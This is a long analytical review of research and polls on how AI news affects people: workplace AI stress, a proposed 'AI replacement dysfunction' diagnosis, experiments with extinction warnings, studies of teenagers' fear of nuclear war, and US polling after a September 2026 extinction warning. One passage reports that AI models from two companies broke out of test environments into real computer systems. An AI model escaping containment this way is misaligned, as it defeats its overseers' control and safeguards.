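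A second Finnish study, *Social comparison contributes to work exhaustion in the context of workplace AI* (Savolainen, Osma and colleagues, 2026), found that workers who used AI daily were no more exhausted than other workers. It surveyed 2,109 workers in the autumn of 2024 and followed them for a year, with 1,479 taking part in the last of three surveys. People who often compared themselves with others were more exhausted, and an exploratory analysis suggested that frequent AI use was associated with exhaustion only among them. Both studies could still be right, because exhaustion is more severe than stress. Frequent users might be under more pressure without being exhausted by it.

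The German and Finnish comparisons measure the effects of AI at work, so they could not have detected distress from news that reached everyone. If a year of headlines about layoffs had made all Finnish workers more anxious, AI users and non-users would both have reported more stress, and the gap between them would have stayed at 4.4 points.

### Students who rethink their careers

Students can't lose jobs they don't yet have, but they can more easily change direction. Zhang, Long and Chen (2026), in *When AI threatens future careers*, tested how a threat from AI affects their plans. In December 2025, Chinese undergraduates named the field they hoped to enter, then read a randomly assigned text in which AI posed either a high or a low threat to jobs there. They rated how far they saw the situation as a challenge (something that would push them to explore new possibilities) and as a hindrance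 (something that would stop them using their abilities). The 205 students whose answers were usable gave these average ratings, from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Low threat | High threat | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 2.98 | 4.52 | 1.23 |
| Hindrance | 3.33 | 4.64 | 1.04 |

Students who read the high-threat text rated AI higher both as an opportunity and as an obstacle, and students who gave a high rating for one tended to give a high rating for the other. Seeing AI as an opportunity was linked to an intention to look for new career goals, and seeing it as an obstacle was linked to an intention to give up old ones. The correlations that Zhang and colleagues report imply that the high-threat text raised the intention to abandon old goals (by nearly 0.8 standard deviations) more than the intention to find new ones (by about 0.3).

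The effects are far larger than those in the news experiments, probably because the questions were about the scenario. Students who had just read that AI would transform their field were asked whether "this situation" would restrict them, and they could answer yes without believing the text. Nobody read a neutral text, so part of the difference between the groups may come from the low-threat text reassuring its readers. The study measured intentions within minutes of reading and didn't check whether anyone later changed course or felt worse.

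Giving up a career goal could be a good decision for a student if AI is about to shrink that occupation, but a serious mistake if the occupation will do fine. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 458 students who were preparing to start work. Those with a proactive personality (a habit of spotting opportunities and acting on them) were more likely to see the threat from AI as a challenge. They were not significantly less likely to see it as a hindrance, possibly because even a proactive student can recognise that the job market is out of their control.

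### Fear of missing out on AI

Some people fear colleagues who are good with AI more than they fear AI itself. *Fear of missing out on AI is linked to anxiety and depression* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey of 557 US adults by the psychologist Chi-Lin Yu. The survey measured whether people felt anxious when they saw others use AI skilfully, or exhausted by trying to keep up. More than one in nine scored high overall. Younger adults and women were more likely to have this fear, while income and education made no difference.

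People with higher scores reported more symptoms of anxiety and depression over the previous two weeks, but Petrova notes that people who are already depressed may be more likely to feel left behind. Participants who did better on a 20-question test of practical AI knowledge had less of this fear, while their general opinion of AI made no difference. Knowledge may protect people, or anxious people may avoid AI and so learn less about it.

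The "one in nine" figure depends on the researcher's cutoff for a high score, and, as with the AI Anxiety Scale, some of the questions may measure what people have noticed about AI as well as their anxiety. For example, nearly 40% of participants agreed that they were concerned AI was developing faster than they had expected. In Quinnipiac's poll, 51% of adults said simply that it was moving faster than they had expected, and many of them may have been reporting an observation rather than a worry.

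### "AI replacement dysfunction"

In September 2025 the medical journal *Cureus* published *Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction (AIRD)*, in which McNamara and Thornton (2025) proposed a name for this kind of distress. They defined AIRD as an intense and persistent fear of losing one's job or becoming obsolete because of AI, often severe enough to interfere with daily life. Symptoms could include anxiety, insomnia, hopelessness and a loss of professional identity. The paper contains no new data. They did not survey workers, describe any patients or test a treatment.

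They proposed a screening questionnaire with five statements, each scored from 0 to 4. They suggested that a total of 10 or more might call for further exploration, but noted that nobody had yet validated the questionnaire or established a cut-off. It would flag some people who are fine. For example, a 64-year-old travel agent might mildly regret that AI is taking over her profession, consider her skills obsolete and, a year from retirement, see no future in her career. She could score 4 on each of those three statements, for a total of 12, even if she is looking forward to retirement.

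The evidence cited for the condition is thin. McNamara and Thornton wrote that a 2025 study had found a correlation between AI implementation in the workplace and both anxiety and depression. They cite Lițan's survey, but it measured how stressful people found AI, not whether their workplace had introduced it, and about a third of the participants weren't employees. Some reference numbers also lead to the wrong paper. For example, the claim that stress is common among workers whose jobs AI might make obsolete cites a 1999 paper on a depression questionnaire. McNamara and Thornton also recommend adapting "work stress items" from the GAD-7, which has no such items.

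Some people do lose sleep over AI and their careers, and a doctor who asks about work may help them sooner. But they may not need a separate diagnosis, since psychiatrists already use "adjustment disorder" for excessive distress after an identifiable stress such as losing a job. McNamara and Thornton tell clinicians to consider that diagnosis, but they don't explain how to distinguish it from AIRD.

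Press coverage presented the proposal as a finding. In February 2026, the website Futurism published Landymore's *It Turns Out That Constantly Telling Workers They're About to Be Replaced*, whose headline went on to claim "grim psychological effects", although nobody had measured the effects of constantly telling workers this. The article itself was more careful and mentioned that AIRD was not a recognised diagnosis, but many people read only headlines. Yahoo Health and Gizmodo ran similar articles, according to *Devastating Psychological Impacts*, a blog post by the journal Cureus. The post called the paper a "study" and celebrated the coverage, then added that McNamara was looking for a research project to build the evidence base.

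A reporter could have avoided the mistake by asking how many people the researchers had studied. An accurate headline would have been something like "Psychiatrists should watch for distress about AI and jobs, two researchers argue", though it would have attracted fewer readers.

### News, changes at work or a weak job market?

No study has measured how much each of these three causes contributes to workers' distress, and polls can't separate them because AI news, the use of AI at work, and layoffs have all increased since 2022. But there is enough evidence for a rough judgement about each.

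The evidence is strongest for changes at work. Kemp found that half of employed Americans use AI in their job at least a few times a year. If the Finnish estimate is causal and applies to US workers, about two in every hundred of them are stressed because they use AI. That is several million people, but a small part of all stress at work. Using AI may also cause some of the fear of replacement. Makridis found that people who used it at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to think their job was very likely to disappear, perhaps because they had seen how much of the job AI can do.

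The weak job market probably explains more of the fear than polls about AI suggest. According to Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*, about 21% of US employees reported layoffs at their company in the first quarter of 2026, after the share had nearly tripled from mid-2022. Yet Gallup found that only 1% of people out of work because of a layoff named AI or automation as the main cause, while employers gave AI as the reason for 28% of the job cuts they announced in November. These two figures come from different times, and both are doubtful, because laid-off workers may not know the real reason and employers may prefer crediting new technology to admitting poor sales. If the workers are closer to the truth, many people who say they fear AI are reacting to layoffs that had little to do with it. The students Huang and colleagues surveyed worried more about finding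 a satisfactory job at all (3.4 out of 5 on average) than about AI replacing them (3.1).

The contribution of news is the least certain. Few people have lost a job to AI themselves. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a poll of 1,250 employed adults in which about 3% had done so since 2023, though the poll misses anyone still out of work. Roughly ten times as many are worried, so most of them must have got the idea that AI threatens jobs from news, from other people or from using AI. News is therefore a likely source of that belief, but there is no good evidence on whether it causes much lasting anxiety or depression among workers.

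## How warnings of extinction and loss of control affect readers

People who read that AI might wipe out humanity usually rate that outcome as slightly more likely afterwards. Researchers have measured this change several times since late 2022, but they have rarely checked whether readers were distressed, slept badly or changed their plans. The best long-term evidence about living with a threat on this scale comes from teenagers who feared nuclear war in the 1980s and early 1990s.

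### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*. Other critics also argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Researchers call this claim the distraction hypothesis.

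*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American, between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

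Depending on the experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be. The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines. P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many could produce three or four "significant" results by chance alone, so the table uses their P values adjusted for the number of tests.

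| What people rated | Experiment | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| The same (1–5) | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same (1–10) | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| The same (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
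| The same (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Assuming a typical standard deviation of about 1.2 on the five-point scale, the effect was a little over 0.2 standard deviations, which is small by convention.

Readers' ratings of present harms rose in six of the seven estimates, whereas they should have fallen if the distraction hypothesis were true of readers. The exception was a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The third experiment was larger and did not repeat that fall. Its estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. The average of the estimates from the second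 and third experiments is a fall of about 0.15 points, but the true change could easily be zero.

The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, treating the result as an example of one worry about AI increasing another. The six increases fit that idea, but only one was significant after adjustment.

The study comes close to establishing that reading a few headlines about extinction does not make people noticeably less concerned about present harms in the next few minutes. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025), Hoes says that debate about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones, which is a more careful claim than the paper's title.

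The wider version of the distraction hypothesis concerns scarce resources. A reader can rate both extinction and bias 9 out of 10, but a newspaper has one front page and a parliament has limited time for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even for individual readers, ratings don't measure salience, meaning how high people rank an issue among the problems that matter to them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank outcomes, but based their conclusion on the ratings.

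*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides one version of the distraction argument into two steps: talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and the hype and investment draw attention away from present harms. The first step is doubtful because the release of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. The second is also doubtful, since companies have their own reasons to care about immediate harms that damage their brands. Testing the argument would require tracking hearings, grants and enforcement before and after bursts of extinction coverage, which an experiment on readers can't do.

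Gilardi also said that people are "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes. The participants rated present harms as more likely, but neither of their ratings measures worry. They also rated the impact of the two as about equal, which is strange if they took the catastrophic outcomes literally. *What's scaring people about AI?* provides better support. In October 2025, Travis M. asked 403 people how concerned they were about 16 issues, and they were most concerned about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, by a wide margin.

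### How far a warning moves beliefs

In early 2026, stories spread about Moltbook, a social network where AI agents (programs that can act without step-by-step instructions) post messages to each other. Soon afterwards, researchers randomly assigned 170 Americans to read a short article about either such networks or people-centred uses of AI. The preprint *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* reports that those who read about the networks saw AI as a greater existential threat, and that heavy users of AI accounted for most of the effect.

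For general anxiety about AI, which was a separate question, the abstract reports only that "a similar pattern emerged", without giving the size of the effect. That could mean that anxiety rose across the whole group or mainly among heavy users. Either way, someone can report more anxiety about AI without being more tense or sleeping worse.

The experiment is also small. With about 85 people in each group, a difference has to reach 0.3 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the published effect is probably larger than the true one. The finding about heavy users is based on even fewer people, but it is plausible because Makridis found that American workers who used AI often were also more likely to think their jobs would disappear. Some of the gap between the groups may come from the comparison article, which described helpful uses of AI and may have reassured its readers.

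Humans drove much of the Moltbook activity that alarmed people. Agents there tend to post on a regular cycle unless a person steps in, so Li (2026) measured how regular each account's timing was over fourteen days. Only 15.3% of active agents looked autonomous, while 54.8% showed signs of human influence. Li concluded that the viral stories about agents founding religions and declaring hostility to humanity were overwhelmingly human-driven. Anyone who raised their estimate of the danger because of those stories did so partly on false evidence. A study that treats every rise in perceived risk as greater awareness would have wrongly counted them as better informed.

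A longer, more thorough discussion changed beliefs by only a few points. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same survey questions before and after the event.

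*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that people's average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. The question told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one range among the seven that people could choose from. Estimates rose for 29 people, fell for 6 and stayed the same for 54.

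Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers also became much more confident in their answers. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign of greater clarity, but an hour's discussion can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

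This audience was very unusual. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question, without the assumption about unimpeded development, and their median answer was 5%. The audience poll had no control group, and people who had just listened to Soares, one of the paper's two authors, may have felt some pressure to agree, even though the poll was anonymous. It also did not ask how anyone felt.

The earliest tests are now mostly of historical interest. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, showed articles and videos about AI to 500 American and Dutch people in ten groups of 50. According to its *Paper Summary*, participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more items on Americans, again with 50 people per item, and average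 concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale.

Groups of 50 are too small to show which article works best. In a group of that size, a percentage near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. In the April tests, 52% of people moved AI up their list of likely causes of extinction after reading *The Economist*, 48% after an essay in *Time* and about 30% after items from Fox News. The first two figures are statistically indistinguishable, and the gap between *The Economist* and Fox News is only just larger than chance would usually produce. With seven items to compare, a gap of that size between the best and the worst would not be surprising even if all seven were equally effective.

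The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Participants estimated the risk, watched or read a warning about it, then immediately answered the same question again. Some must have guessed what answer the researchers expected. Being asked twice may also have changed some answers by itself, as in Huseynov's experiment with students.

These participants also knew much less about the subject than people do now. Before seeing anything, only about 7% of the first participants named AI as one of three likely causes of human extinction. By April 2023, 12% did. People who see a warning in late 2026 are much more likely to have heard it before, so it may change their beliefs less.

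### Belief is not distress

When the Existential Risk Observatory published its first results, a commenter objected to measuring success by how many people "now have a new nightmare to stress them out". The organisation replied that it hadn't heard of anyone very stressed by the material. That may well be true, but the organisation hadn't asked any questions that would have revealed such stress.

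Other researchers have come only slightly closer to measuring distress:

| Study | Nearest thing to a measure of distress |
|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | "Feelings toward AI", in one experiment of three |
| *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* | General anxiety about AI |
| Kestin and Soares | None |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Concern from 0 to 10, in the April 2023 tests |

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, by Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, describes an experiment in which 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article raised the share of people who gave extinction risk the highest possible rating, from 2% to 9%. Participants also reported how they had felt while reading, mainly so that Johanna could check that the articles had the intended tone. Fear is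 a normal response to a frightening article, and the experiment did not test whether anyone was still afraid later that day.

In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, 300 people answered questions about death, fate, guilt and meaning, and 90% agreed with the statement "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety". The statement does not mention AI, and the study had no comparison group or answers from the same people before they had heard of the danger, so it can't show how much of this anxiety AI caused. The 90% figure is also so high that the sample or the wording is probably unusual.

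In psychiatry, Jo treats catastrophic fear about the future as one form of AI anxiety and suggests that media stories and experts' warnings may strengthen it, especially in people who find uncertainty hard to tolerate. This is a reasonable hypothesis for a clinician to keep in mind, but these experiments have not collected the evidence needed to test it.

None of the studies measured sleep or hopelessness, and the evidence on life plans is anecdotal. Futurism's *AI Death Cult*, drawing on a report in *The Atlantic*, says that Soares has stopped saving for retirement because "I just don't expect the world to be around." Soares works on the danger full time, so his choice is weak evidence of how a casual news reader would react. It does show that belief can change someone's life plans without any obvious distress. An anxiety questionnaire would miss a 30-year-old who calmly stops paying into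 a pension, even though the decision could do serious harm if the forecast is wrong.

### What fear of nuclear war did to young people

Psychologists have more experience with nuclear war, an older threat to everyone at once. *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) reviewed surveys from several countries. The share of boys in their last year of US high school who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7% in 1976 to 31% in 1982. By then, more than a third of boys and girls agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be humanity's fate within their lifetimes. Most also agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

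Some of these surveys included questions about life plans. In a 1984 Gallup poll of 514 American teenagers, 49% said the possibility of nuclear war had some influence on how they planned for the future, and 25% called that influence serious. In a survey of more than a thousand Toronto students the same year, 24% said they felt at least some wish to live for the present and stop thinking about the future. The teenagers were describing their own motives, and the surveys did not measure whether they actually studied or saved less.

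The longest follow-up of individual teenagers' fear and later distress comes from Finland. *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues, 2004) is based on a survey of students at ten high schools, aged about 17 on average, in the six weeks before the Gulf War began in January 1991. In 1995, those who had agreed to a follow-up filled in the General Health Questionnaire, which screens for anxiety, depression and similar problems. The analysis covered 626 people.

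| Fear of nuclear war in the previous four weeks | People | High distress score in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 262 | 24% |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32% |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 42% |

After adjustment for general proneness to anxiety and for immature ways of dealing with conflict, such as denial, weekly fear was associated with about twice the odds of a high score. Odds are the number of people with a high score divided by the number without one. In the "never" group they were 63 to 199, which is a risk of 24%. Doubling those odds gives a risk of about 39%, which is 1.6 times as high rather than twice. The middle group's risk was not significantly raised after adjustment.

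The students' fear came before their distress in 1995, so that distress can't have caused it. But the students who were afraid every week may already have been more vulnerable, which Poikolainen and colleagues accept as one explanation. Proneness to anxiety predicted distress much more strongly than fear of war did, with the odds of distress about 4.5 times higher in the most anxious group than in the least anxious. The researchers excluded 23 people who had already used mental health services, but a student who was unhappy in 1990 and had told nobody would have stayed in the study. The analysis also left out other fears, so a student who worried about war, exams and a parent's health would be counted only as afraid of war.

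The study measured fear, not exposure to news, so it gives no reason to think that an average reader of frightening news will be ill in five years. But a teenager who is afraid every week, for whatever reason, may be at higher risk, so a parent or teacher has good reason to ask how they are.

Research since Russia's invasion of Ukraine adds little evidence about causes. Hajek, Kretzler and König (2022), in *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, surveyed 3,091 adults in March 2022 and found that those with more fear of nuclear war were somewhat more likely to have probable depression. The survey measured both in the same week, so it can't show whether one caused the other. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* found a similar link among Czech students. Nearly a quarter of them had begun to prepare for a nuclear accident by learning protective measures, looking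 for shelters or stockpiling supplies. The students' fear was only weakly related to how often they followed news of the war.

### Worried and politically active

Other studies found that young people who worried about nuclear war were doing rather well. Beardslee describes a 1983 survey of 913 Californian students in which the most worried scored better on self-esteem and adjustment. They had also talked more with their parents about nuclear war and were more hopeful that people could prevent it. In Toronto, students who felt afraid every day thought more about their personal futures and believed they had more influence on politics. Students who said they had no fear expressed the most helplessness.

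These results don't necessarily conflict with the Finnish ones, because the two studies measured different things. The Californian students said how worried they were, and a student who follows the news and cares about the world could truthfully answer "very". The Finnish students said how often they had felt fear, and only weekly fear was clearly associated with later problems. The outcomes also differed, since the Californian study measured self-esteem at 16 and the Finnish study measured distress at 21. And because the Californian students were surveyed only once, the confident ones may just have been more willing to admit to worrying.

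People can feel they have influence without using it. In Beardslee's early surveys of 1,143 American students, very few had taken an active political position. Evidence about people who did act comes mainly from Germany, where *Adolescent political activism and long-term happiness* (Boehnke and Wong, 2011) followed young people for 21 years from 1985, when they were about 14. Active supporters of the peace movement worried more about the world and less about themselves than their peers did. Participants who had not been active but had seen a high threat of nuclear war in 1985 reported worse mental health 21 years later than the activists did.

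Boehnke and Wong conclude that failing to act against a perceived threat is a long-term risk to mental health. They may be right, but the teenagers chose whether to join the movement. The activists already worried less about themselves at the start, which suggests that they had better lives, or at least calmer temperaments, before activism could have helped them. *Developmental Trajectories of Political Engagement from Adolescence to Mid-Adulthood* (Shani, Horn and Boehnke, 2020) describes the people in the panel as activists and sympathisers of the peace movement, so the inactive group was not typical of German teenagers either. The study is therefore weak evidence that joining a campaign would make a frightened person feel better.

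Feeling that one has a part to play may matter more than activism itself. The psychologist Matthew Billet, who studies beliefs about the end of the world, told the broadcaster DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they think their own actions matter and expect a utopia to follow. Few people who fear extinction from AI would expect a utopia.

### How far the comparison holds

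Lazarus and Folkman's theory would treat nuclear war and loss of control of AI as similar threats, because both endanger everything a person values and one person can do little about either. Most people also learn about the risk of extinction from AI secondhand, as most teenagers in the 1980s learned about the danger of nuclear war from television, newspapers and school.

Nobody doubted that nuclear weapons could destroy cities, because they had already destroyed two. People still disagree about whether AI could kill everyone, though, and a frightened reader can find experts who think it very unlikely. This may make the fear easier to put aside, but it could also make it harder to live with for someone who keeps searching for a definite answer.

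*High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984* found that, as awareness of the nuclear threat grew, American students tended to decide that war was not imminent rather than become fatalistic. Readers who hear from people in the AI industry that the danger could come within the decade may find it harder to reassure themselves this way, unless they reject the forecast.

Soon after the students in the Finnish study first answered, the Gulf War ended without a nuclear attack, and the United States and Russia began to reduce their arsenals. The students who had been most afraid still had more problems in 1995, when the danger had eased. This makes a general vulnerability the more likely explanation, though the fear may also have done lasting damage. If warnings about AI continue for years and grow more urgent, a teenager who is frightened now may get no such relief, and the Finnish results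 can't show how that would affect them.

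## What the September 2026 extinction warnings changed

On September 8, 2026, an AI researcher's resignation set off weeks of news about human extinction. By the end of the month, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Many people had felt this way for years, so the news alone doesn't explain the figure. Since 2023, concern has risen among liberals but not among conservatives.

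### The warnings and the replies

After three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts views rather than people, so the number of readers was probably smaller.

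Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act in line with human goals and values), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, a figure that soon made headlines such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He was talking about future systems, and *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) noted that he considered the risk from existing models low.

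Other researchers supported the warning. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Amodei also wrote that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call to slow down.

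Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development. The Pentagon rejected the warning, Constantin reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). President Trump dismissed warnings of existential risk and continued to treat AI as an economic priority, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

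Some sceptics still thought AI was dangerous. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepted that AI poses many real risks but found no credible account of how it would kill everybody by 2030. Franzen was more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. In October, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argued in *Expert Comment* that the public should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn about their own technology.

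Most of this was evidence about what people in the industry believe, rather than new evidence about AI. Marcus considers Coxon a good witness to his colleagues' thinking, but not an authority on whether humanity will survive. The statements also weren't independent, since Hubinger was replying to a former colleague's post. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions caused by AI.

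More direct evidence had come that summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Those incidents showed that safeguards had failed, but they were far from anything that could kill everyone.

### What the polls asked

Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico on September 13–15, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The Express Tribune reports that 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. News stories gave the combined share as "about two-thirds", though it is 63%.

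Other pollsters asked related questions that month. The table also draws on CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a second Quinnipiac University poll, and two YouGov polls, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

| Poll | September 2026 | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
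| Politico and Public First | Interviews on 13–15 | How great a risk there is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS News | Published on 18 | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry |
| YouGov, with *The Economist* | Interviews on 18–21 | How serious AI's risks are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans |
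| Quinnipiac | Published on 30 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very and 35% somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | During the month | Concern that AI will cause the end of humanity | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives |

The wording of the question makes a large difference. Even among liberals, YouGov's figure was 61%, 12 points below Quinnipiac's figure for all adults. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to agree with than that it "will" end the human race. Comparing one pollster's August figure with the other's September figure could therefore show a large change even if nobody had changed their mind.

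The same problem means that two polls taken eleven months apart don't show a 10-point rise in belief in extinction. In October 2025, 53% of Americans thought it "likely" that AI would destroy humanity. In the later poll, 63% told Public First that there was at least a moderate risk.

Someone who thinks, like Hubinger, that the chance of extinction is a little over 10% should answer no if asked whether extinction is likely. The same person could reasonably call the risk moderate or even significant, since few people would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. They could also answer "realistic" to the question YouGov (2026) asked Britons on September 10, which was whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect".

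The apparent change also depends on the cut-off. If only "significant" and "almost certain" count as equivalent to "likely", the September figure is 37% and belief in extinction seems to have fallen by 16 points, though neither subtraction measures a change in opinion.

Many people also use "likely" loosely. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. But 70% thought the same of nuclear weapons, 67% of world war, 62% of an act of God, 36% of a global inability to have children and 25% of an alien invasion. Those six figures add up to 304%, so respondents called at least three causes likely on average, even though humanity can go extinct only once. The average stays above two even if nuclear weapons and world war count as one cause. Some respondents probably meant that the event was possible,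 or that it would be very bad.

None of the questions measured how frightened people felt day to day. Yet Landymore (2026) reported the Politico poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Without the 26% who saw only a moderate risk, there is no majority. The word "now" also suggests a change, which a single poll can't show.

### What changed when pollsters repeated a question

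A few pollsters have asked the same question more than once. YouGov has repeated a question about extinction, and Quinnipiac has repeated one about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) gives Quinnipiac's earlier results. Semafor reports a similar question from an annual survey by Bentley University and Gallup. In YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026), people ticked the words that described how they felt about advances in AI.

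| Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| The same, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |
| More harm than good in daily life, Quinnipiac | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| The same | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| More harm than good, Bentley and Gallup | 31% (2025) | Nearly 40% (2026, before September) |
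| "Concerned" about advances in AI | 47% (March 2025) | 47% (April 2026) |

The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to be chance. If each poll included about 300 liberals, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a difference of more than about 8 points. Since liberals make up roughly a quarter to a third of American adults, their change alone would have raised the national figure by five or six points. Conservatives did not measurably change.

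It is harder to tell how much of the rise happened in September. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults that November how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", 43% were very or somewhat concerned. In early 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI, and 41% were concerned. Anyone concerned about AI should logically also be concerned about "a technology", so concern about AI should have been no higher than 41% then. This hints that much of the rise came later in the year, but more people may say they are concerned about a specific danger than a general one because it is easier to picture.

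Quinnipiac's results, by contrast, suggest that general opinion of AI had already soured before Coxon resigned. The share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in the year before March 2026, then did not rise between March and September. But people can expect AI to make their days easier while fearing that it will eventually kill them, so these results don't rule out a rise in fear of extinction.

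YouGov's two surveys, which both found 47% concerned, could also have missed a rise in how worried people were. People could only tick "concerned" or leave it blank, so someone who went from slightly uneasy to very worried would have given the same answer both times. This may be why YouGov found no change in a year when Quinnipiac found a large one.

### Explanations other than the warnings

Much happened in the three years between YouGov's two measurements besides a week of alarming posts. The most obvious rival explanation for any recent rise is the summer's break-outs, which made loss of control easier to imagine and came shortly before both Coxon's posts and the polls.

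Growing AI use may also have contributed. In YouGov's 2023 survey of extinction threats, 63% of people who used AI tools often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If 30% of the population then went from never using AI to using it often, and became as concerned as the existing frequent users, national concern would rise by about 8 points (0.30 × 26) without any new warnings. But this can't easily explain why only liberals changed, unless they took up AI much faster than conservatives did.

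A political explanation fits that pattern better. In 2023, conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals. By 2026, a Republican president was promoting AI and dismissing talk of extinction, while Sanders was one of AI's best-known opponents in Congress. Liberals may have become more suspicious of a technology they associate with Trump. Another possible explanation, which would produce the same four percentages, is that the warnings alarmed everyone and Trump's dismissal then reassured conservatives.

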